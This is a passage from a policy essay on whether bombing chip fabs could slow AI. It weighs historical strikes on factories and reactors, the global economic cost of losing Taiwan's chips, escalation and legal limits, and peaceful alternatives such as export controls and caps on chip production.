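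The red line has also become harder to use since they wrote. Leading companies have gradually handed over a growing share of their research to AI systems. An outside government would struggle to tell exactly when the research became fully automatic, which is the problem Wildeford and Delaney described.

Fabs fit this strategy even less well than data centres do. They are easier to observe, because a leading-edge fab is too large to hide, but making chips is an ordinary business and nothing inside a fab shows that someone is about to build superintelligence. An attack would also hurt every country that buys advanced chips, including the attacker and its allies, and the damage would take years to repair. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to begin with mild sabotage and escalate only if a rival ignores the warning, but destroying a fab doesn't allow for that gradual approach.

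MAIM also conflicts somewhat with the advice to build fabs at home. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a major escalation. New fabs in Arizona would make American AI less dependent on Taiwan, and Chinese leaders who thought like those Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe might see that as a reason to act before the fabs were finished. But once enough of the Arizona fabs were running, China would have much less to gain by attacking the fabs in Taiwan.

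Other analysts would drop the threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the great powers restrain themselves and reassure one another. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Under their strategy, it would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If that worked, a government that fell behind in AI would have less reason to fear defeat and therefore to consider a preventive strike.

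## What past attacks on factories and reactors achieved

Governments have attacked factories and reactors to hold back an enemy's technology. These attacks usually seem to have caused delays of months or a few years, much shorter than the attackers claimed, and the attack on Iraq seems to have made the country try harder. Losing chip factories would probably cause a longer delay, because they would be much harder to replace.

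### German ball bearings, 1943–44

Almost every complex weapon of the Second World War needed ball bearings, which let a machine's moving parts turn with little friction. The German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million a month. Five plants in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made nearly two-thirds of Germany's supply, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). Allied planners reasoned, much as people now do about TSMC, that destroying the main source of an essential part should halt everything that depended on it.

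The best evidence on the results comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study whose teams visited hundreds of bombed sites and interviewed thousands of people. Its summary report, reprinted in Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, estimated that Schweinfurt made only about half of Germany's bearings. After the first American raid, in August 1943, the town's output fell to 35% of its previous level. If other plants kept working normally, Germany lost between a third and just over two-fifths of its bearing production.

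A second raid in October did more damage, but the attackers lost 60 of 229 bombers, according to WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories*. They did not return for four months. The German government used the pause to put one official in charge of the industry, with first claim on workers and materials. Factories drew on large stocks of bearings while engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Managers moved production to scattered sites, which was easier because the machines had survived much better than the buildings.

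Bearing output returned to its old level by autumn 1944, about a year after the first raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed its study of the overall effects of bombing, later called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in an essay published in Outlook India. Fighter production rose in early 1944, after heavy bombing.

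Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained where the planners had gone wrong. Many economists described industry with input-output models, in which each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In such a model, output is

Y = min(x₁ ÷ a₁, x₂ ÷ a₂, …),

where x₁ is the available amount of the first input, a₁ is the amount that one unit of output needs, and so on for the other inputs. If bearings are the scarcest input and their supply falls by 40%, the output of everything that contains them falls by 40% too.

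According to the economic historian Mark Harrison in Naked Capitalism's *Economic Warfare*, Olson objected that this conclusion follows only because the model rules out substitution. Germany could take bearings away from less important uses and move workers and money from other industries to rebuild the lost plants. If essential weapons needed half of all bearings, for example, a 40% loss would still leave enough for all of them, and the whole shortage would fall on other users.

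Substitution has limits, because a country eventually runs out of less important uses to sacrifice. Harrison and Voth found that both Britain and Germany shifted the burden of economic warfare onto civilians, and that Germany's leaders feared demanding too much of them. German war production started to fall only after the Allies had put in far more time and effort than they had expected.

Some Germans thought that attacks on bearings could have been decisive. One man interrogated after the war said that bombing the chemical industry would have been enough to leave Germany defenceless, and named ball bearings and power stations as targets of the same kind (EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022)). Because of the four-month pause, nobody can say what continuous attacks would have done. The Survey also judged Allied airpower as a whole "decisive in the war in Western Europe"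 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*). Schweinfurt is therefore good evidence that a country can recover from a few attacks on a key industry, but weaker evidence about the effects of continuous attacks.

### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, usually called Osirak, before it started operating. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed that the raid set Iraq's nuclear ambitions back by at least a decade. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later put the delay at up to 15 years. Iraq still had no nuclear bomb when the United States and its allies went to war with it in 1991, and several senior American officials partly credited the raid.

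In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter (2005) doubted that the Osiraq reactor would have produced a bomb soon. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA's) to 8 kilograms (Israel's). Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed between seven months and five years to make enough for one weapon, assuming the effort went undetected.

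If Iraq had diverted plutonium from the Osirak reactor, somebody would probably have noticed. French technicians worked there continuously, and international inspectors were due to visit at least once a month. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, and France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it found out. Iraqi scientists had also not solved several weapon design problems by 1991. Reiter concluded that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by then even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

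The Iraqi government responded to the attack by greatly expanding its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and later put him in charge of the programme. According to Reiter, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while its scientists worked elsewhere in secret.

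The June 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects, according to *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources. The raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. In a passage quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer wrote that Iraq had no staff, organisation or budget dedicated to building a bomb before the raid, but had all three by September. A decade later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

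The best defence of the raid, which Reiter credits to the analyst Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq onto the slower route. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, and many technical problems kept it from succeeding by 1991. Reiter replied that Iraq was close to succeeding. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and a former weapons inspector estimated two bombs' worth by 1995. On that view, the Gulf War rather than the raid stopped Iraq from getting the bomb.

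It is uncertain how much of the growth the raid caused. Saddam had described the purchase of the reactor in 1975 as a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, so he might have expanded the programme anyway. But in a classified assessment at the time, described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the US State Department judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have done more harm than good. It also correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

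The evidence suggests that the attack delayed Iraq modestly at most, and that a greater danger followed. If Iraq's new route took five times as much work but had 17 times as many scientists, it could still have finished sooner. Real projects don't speed up in proportion to their staff, and Iraq's was badly run, so the example shows only how a larger effort could cancel out the delay.

### Iran's nuclear sites, 2025–26

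In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Official estimates of the setback varied widely (Fortune, 2025; Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*; Washington Examiner, *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*; Middle East Eye, 2026).

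| Who made the estimate | When | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in an early assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | "Many years" |
| The Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years, "probably closer to two" |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | About six months |

The last row compares two estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought it would take three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would take about nine months to a year. Some of the longer estimates cover other tasks. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main nuclear sites. A country that already has highly enriched uranium might need much less equipment to make one bomb than to restore a whole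 nuclear industry.

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was also meant partly to prevent an Iranian bomb. Two months later, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran would need up to a year to build one, according to a Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, although Israel had also struck several important nuclear facilities.

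Independent experts reached a similar view in August. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that the strikes had slowed the programme significantly without ending it. "The capability is largely still there," said Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations. Iran was believed to have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, just short of weapons grade and enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought most of it was still buried near Isfahan.

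All these estimates are now harder to check, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

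Nobody can yet tell whether Iran will follow Iraq and make a more determined attempt to build a bomb. In July, American analysts thought continued strikes were unlikely to soften the Iranian government's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). In November, Iran raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90%, which is weapons grade, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Iran might have raised it only as a bargaining tactic.

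### What a wider set of attacks suggests

In *Attacking the Atom*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks had delayed the target's programme, though only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

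The peacetime result rests on very few cases. By their count, Israel had carried out the only two such strikes since 1941, one on Osirak and one on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Governments also presumably attack when they expect to succeed, so the average result probably overstates what an attack on a randomly chosen programme would achieve.

Kreps and Fuhrmann's assessment of the Osirak attack sounds more favorable than Braut-Hegghammer's, partly because they measured something different. They asked whether the attack delayed Iraq's ability to build a bomb, while Braut-Hegghammer also considered whether it made Iraq more likely to get one eventually. The same raid could delay a bomb and still make a country more likely to get one in the end.

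A later article by Fuhrmann and Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), attributed the success of the Israeli strikes, such as it was, to two weaknesses that Iraq and Syria shared. Each had concentrated its key facilities in one place, and both depended on foreign suppliers. France, for instance, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected strikes on Iran to be less effective because it had spread out its facilities, probably had some secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild. The estimates since 2025 largely support this prediction.

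In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the effect of an attack also depends on the target country's technical skill. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more invested in doing so, so attacking it may gain less time and make its government more determined.

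The attacks that worked best came long before the feared weapon was ready. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law. A strike on fabs to slow AI would have the same problem, because it would also have to come years early.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied why governments attack, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. A government's belief that the other country would use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways mattered more. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation held the United States back from striking the Soviet programme, though an average over many cases cannot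 show why one government held back.

They argued in 2012 that an attack usually requires a history of violent conflict between the two countries, and that the lack of one made a strike on Iran less likely. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly for the first time in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the following year. That order of events fits their theory, even though they had thought such a strike unlikely.

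### How chip factories compare

An attacker would know where the fabs were, whereas the countries that bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 had not found all of them. But the chips already in data centres would survive, much as Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes on its nuclear sites. The surviving chips would matter less than the uranium, because AI companies need their computing power to keep growing, while a government that wants one bomb needs only a fixed amount of uranium.

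Fabs would also take much longer to replace than bearing plants did. Germany restored its bearing output in about a year, while one new fab takes three to five years. German managers could move surviving machines into scattered workshops, but chips made in small, scattered fabs would be very expensive.

Olson's point about substitution also applies to chips, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers. AI uses 36% of TSMC's 3nm capacity, so in principle TSMC could lose the other 64%, far more than Germany lost in 1943, and AI companies could still get as many wafers as before. But losing Taiwan would probably remove more than 64% of that capacity. German arms makers also needed only enough bearings to maintain production and expand it at an ordinary rate, while AI companies would fall short of their usual growth even if their wafer supply held steady.

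The owners of a destroyed fab could get help rebuilding much more easily than Iraq did. After the Osirak raid, a supplier could abandon Iraq's reactor with little harm to anyone else, but far more companies and governments would want chip production restored. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have also mastered the technology, so they are among the countries that Braut-Hegghammer would expect to rebuild. China's fabs are the exception because export controls already prevent them from buying the best foreign machines.

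The Allies were already at war with Germany when they began bombing Schweinfurt. The countries that own leading-edge fabs are at peace, so an attacker would have to start a war to reach them. In nuclear cases, the attacker usually feared the country it bombed. Fab owners mostly make chips for others, so a government afraid of American AI would be attacking Taiwan for what companies in California might do. Fuhrmann and Kreps's condition of past violence between attacker and target would apply to China and Taiwan, which fought over several islands in the 1950s, but not to the United States and Taiwan.

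Governments that lost their chip supply might also respond as Iraq did after Osirak. Some AI companies now publish details of their models and let outside groups evaluate them. After a strike, a government might decide that AI was too important to leave exposed, take over the leading projects and run them in secret with far more money. The attack would still have destroyed years of chip production, but other countries would know much less about how that government was using its remaining chips.

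## Economic damage, retaliation and escalation

A strike on Taiwan's chip factories would probably cost the world trillions of dollars a year. Slowing AI everywhere would also mean attacking countries that have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Most analysts therefore consider a strike unrealistic or counterproductive. The economic argument against a strike is strong, although most of the published estimates measure a war or blockade rather than the loss of the factories alone. The risks of retaliation and of ending cooperation on AI are harder to quantify, but they matter more to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone.

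### What the cost estimates measure

The most detailed estimate, from Bloomberg Economics (2026), puts the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. That is more than the world lost in the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. The estimate includes lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that US–China trade stops completely, that China and US allies put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. South Korea would lose 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9% and the United States 6.6%. Taiwan's loss of 40% is an assumption based on other modern wars.

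Bloomberg estimates that if China blockaded Taiwan for a year without invading, world output would fall by 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research organisation in Sydney, puts the cost of a blockade lower, at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the institute counted lower investment and consumption, more volatile markets, less trade, and lower output in industries that need chips.

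The two also disagree about who would suffer most. Vision of Humanity's *Assessing the Global Economic Ramifications of a Chinese Blockade on Taiwan* calls its figure conservative and expects China and Taiwan to bear $1.6 trillion of the loss, nearly 60%. It projects that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by almost 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's model. Bloomberg expects much more of the damage to reach factories in other countries.

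The institute estimates that a full war would cost $10 trillion, close to Bloomberg's estimate. But its article on Vision of Humanity gives no breakdown, so it only weakly confirms Bloomberg's figure. Bloomberg's estimates have also varied. An earlier one, reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was $10 trillion. In June 2026, TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* reported newer Bloomberg estimates that a war would reduce world output by more than 8% and cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year.

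In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan. McKinsey estimated that American output would fall by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, a combined loss of $5.3 trillion. The results were confidential until Mickle reported them in a New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

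Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* adds up the business that a blockade would put at risk, rather than estimating lost output. Companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, on the simple assumption that an industry buying a third of its chips from TSMC would lose a third of its sales. Another $565 billion in trade with Taiwan would be at risk, as would more than $270 billion of China's trade, which banks would stop financing.

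| Who made the estimate | Event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the United States and China | $10.6 trillion in the first year, 9.6% of world output |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | War over Taiwan | $10 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | One-year blockade | About $5.9 trillion, 5.3% of world output |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion in the first year, 2.8% of world output |
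| McKinsey | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of American output and 16% of Chinese output |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of yearly business at risk |

### How much of the cost comes from lost chips

Bloomberg's blockade scenario removes Taiwan's chips for a year without any fighting. Its estimated loss of 5.3 percentage points also includes some damage from tariffs and falling markets, so the loss of Taiwan's chips accounts for at most 5.3 of the 9.6 points in Bloomberg's war estimate. The rest comes from the war itself, including closed ports, disrupted trade and the chips that China would stop exporting.

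The chip losses depend heavily on the assumption that the output of anything containing chips falls in line with chip supply. In the blockade, production of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. Like the wartime planning that Olson criticised, the assumption ignores substitution. Manufacturers could save scarce chips for their most valuable products and simplify the others.

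Replacing a chip is harder than replacing most other parts. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that a company changing its source of chips must also change its software design and certification, which can take a long time. A missing chip can also hold up a product worth thousands of times as much. The 2021 chip shortage was much milder than a wartime shortage would be, but car production still fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany, according to Rhodium Group. Bloomberg calculates that world output would fall by more than 15% if every industry that uses chips stopped completely during a war.

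Estimates for the United States differ even more. Bloomberg expects American output to fall by 3.2% in a blockade and 6.6% in a war, while McKinsey expected 11% from the loss of chips alone. McKinsey's client was lobbying for subsidies at the time and had a reason to want a high number, although the client kept the report confidential. Bloomberg also expects the damage to start sooner, with chip inventories running out within weeks. McKinsey found that many of the biggest American technology companies could keep operating for several months, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, a reprint of the Times investigation.

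A strike that destroyed only leading-edge fabs would do less damage in its first year than a blockade, because Taiwan's older factories could keep exporting. But the damage would last longer, because new fabs would take three to five years to build and bring to high volume, while fabs that survived a blockade might need months to resume exports. If the loss began at 5.3% of world output and fell steadily to zero over four years, it would total about $11.7 trillion, slightly more than Bloomberg's estimate for the first year of a war. A three-year halt in chip production would delay AI by perhaps one and a half to two years, so each year of delay would cost very roughly $6–8 trillion.

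Almost any government would consider the economic damage far too expensive to justify the delay. That argument might not persuade people who believe the delay would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, because extinction would permanently end a world economy that produces about $110 trillion a year.

### Who else uses the fabs

Slowing AI is a poor reason to destroy these factories, partly because most of their output is used for other things. AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the remaining supply, so an attack meant to slow AI would hurt phone buyers first.

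Bloomberg Economics expects that a war could cut smartphone sales by as much as 80% once shops had sold their stock. PC makers would do better, losing 30–40% of their revenue, because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors and has its own fabs.

Some of the other chip users provide essential services. Rhodium Group warns that spare parts for telecommunications networks and medical devices could become scarce, as could farming and mining equipment. Taiwan also makes about a third of the basic chips in cars, tractors, phone masts and pacemakers, according to World Trade Scanner. Many of these come from older factories. A strike on leading-edge fabs alone would spare those factories, but a war or blockade would cut off their chips too. Equipment already in hospitals would keep working at first, but the harm would grow as machines broke down and hospitals could not repair or replace them.

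### Retaliation

To end the production of AI chips, an attacker would have to destroy fabs not only in Taiwan but also in South Korea, the United States and China, and later in Japan as new ones opened there. The United States and China have nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan have defence treaties with the United States, which has deliberately avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan.

The American government could close its own fabs by law and pressure its allies, but to stop production in mainland China by force, it would have to bomb the mainland. China would likewise have to attack American soil to stop production there. Either attack would risk nuclear war, and no other country could hope to attack both and survive the response.

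Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion estimate leaves out this kind of escalation. Bloomberg assumes that the war stays in the Asia-Pacific region, with no strikes on either side's homeland and no use of nuclear weapons. A campaign against every leading-edge fab would involve homeland strikes from the first day. Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). That seems high for a war limited to the region, but not for one in which the United States and China bombed each other's territory.

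A country that attacked fabs would also make attacks on its own more likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if China disabled American fabs, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones, perhaps leaving nobody making chips. America's much larger stock of existing chips might then give it an advantage, so a Chinese attack meant to help China catch up could preserve the American lead.

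Data centres would also become more tempting targets, because nobody could quickly replace the chips inside them. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, has prompted a debate about whether the United States should ever strike Chinese data centres to stop an AI project. A government that had lost its chip supply to an attack would probably be much more willing to strike a rival's data centres.

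Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation had not deterred governments from striking nuclear facilities, but the countries that were struck did not have nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack limited to Taiwan would be the closest equivalent, since the United States might not intervene. However, slowing AI everywhere would also require destroying fabs outside Taiwan.

### Secret projects and the end of cooperation

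A strike could also make AI more dangerous. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as vital to national security during a war, there would be attacks on fabs and data centres, assassinations, and secret government projects with little room for safety research or coordination between countries.

Governments would probably give military projects first claim on the remaining chips, as they do with other scarce resources in wartime, and officials would be reluctant to accept tests that delayed those projects. Safety researchers outside government would struggle to pay for experiments once GPU rental prices rose. Independent evaluators could also lose access to the most capable models, which would leave them unable to warn the public about them.

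A strike would also make it harder for governments to cooperate. To agree on limits and check that others were keeping them, countries would have to disclose where their chips were and how they were using them. After a strike, an enemy could use that information to choose its next targets. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and an attacked country with valuable data centres would have the same incentive to hide them.

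A frightening crisis can also bring rivals together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But that crisis ended before either country had attacked the other's territory. China and the United States would probably be less willing to share details of their most important computers soon after one had bombed the other's factories.

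A delay is useful only if people use it to make AI safer. If safety researchers lost their chips and governments stopped sharing information, a delay of one and a half to two years could bring little progress on safety.

### The case for mutual sabotage

The same essay also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that the United States and China might significantly delay human-level AI if they sabotaged each other's AI projects badly enough. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the reasons for expecting such sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that under MAIM the threat of sabotage alone would make countries slow down.

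If present AI methods will probably lead to catastrophe, even a violent delay could be better than none. People who hold this view already consider catastrophe worse than a recession, so economic estimates alone are not a good answer to them.

The argument's weakness is that the sabotage would have to continue for a very long time. Each year without new chips would delay AI by roughly six to eight months, so a ten-year delay would take 15 to 20 years of almost no chip production, with each side destroying fabs whenever the other built them. The two countries would be at war, or close to it, the whole time. The delay would also end much sooner if AI became able to improve itself on the surviving chips.

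### Legal limits

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between countries, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a country can defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Few lawyers would count a strike as self-defence if it aimed to stop AI that a rival might build several years later. The Security Council, including Israel's ally the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

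China considers Taiwan part of its own territory and would call an attack on it an internal matter. Many governments would reject this, but Chatham House notes that Southeast Asian governments are wary of appearing to interfere in what China presents as its internal affairs. China could also veto any UN Security Council resolution against it.

Once a war has started, other rules protect civilian property. An attacker may target only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A fab that makes chips for missiles could meet this test, but fear of what AI might do years later probably would not justify attacking one.

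An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count, such as harm to patients in another country whose hospital cannot replace a broken scanner for lack of chips. Most of the civilian harm from destroying a chip factory would be indirect.

These rules do not reliably restrain powerful countries. In April 2026 Chatham House wrote that the Trump administration had used force against Venezuela and Iran without proper legal justification and had met little resistance. Many analysts have since wondered whether China would now suffer less damage to its reputation if it attacked Taiwan. The law gives governments a good reason to oppose a strike, but it probably would not stop a great power that had already accepted the risk of war.

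Private violence would not work either. Small groups could not achieve the aim, and any attempt would discredit concern about AI.

### Limiting chips without force

Export controls are the most established peaceful method. Despite smuggling, they have helped the United States keep its large lead over China in computing power. But controls mostly change who gets the chips, so they are more useful to a government worried about a rival's AI than to one worried about AI in general.

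Restrictions also encourage the rival to become self-sufficient. Vision of Humanity notes that American restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, although those companies still struggle with performance and with building large systems. American chipmakers lose sales as well. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, models a complete break in which they lose all their revenue from China, some of which could go to competitors in other countries.

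Governments could also withhold the machines and servicing that fabs need. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests doing this to fabs captured by China. It names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three American companies among the few that make irreplaceable equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could limit chip production more generally by licensing fewer new machines.

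Withholding equipment is much easier to reverse than destroying fabs. Officials could tighten the limits gradually and relax them if they turned out to be a mistake. But fabs could keep using the machines they already had, so limits on new ones would take time to have an effect. The three governments would have to agree to give up a lot of business, and Chinese equipment makers would try to win it. Phone makers would also suffer unless the limits applied mainly to the parts that AI uses most. High-bandwidth memory is the obvious candidate, because AI chips use nearly all of it.

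Negotiated limits are the only peaceful method that could slow AI in every major country. Governments could cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model, but better training methods would quickly weaken the cap. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two years. To prevent developers from training such a model, governments would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

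A cap on chip production would be easier to verify, because leading-edge fabs are few and too large to hide. Governments would still have to persuade China to join, and each would worry that others were cheating. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition over human-level AI, points to the limits of traditional arms control. Like a strike, a cap would not remove the chips already in use.

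Even a modest agreement could achieve a useful part of the delay a strike would cause. If countries held chip production at today's level for three years, the world's stock of AI chips would grow 3.8-fold instead of 16-fold. This would delay AI by about six months if methods kept improving at their usual speed, compared with about a year if production stopped completely. Phone makers and hospitals could still buy chips, and governments could end the agreement at any time.
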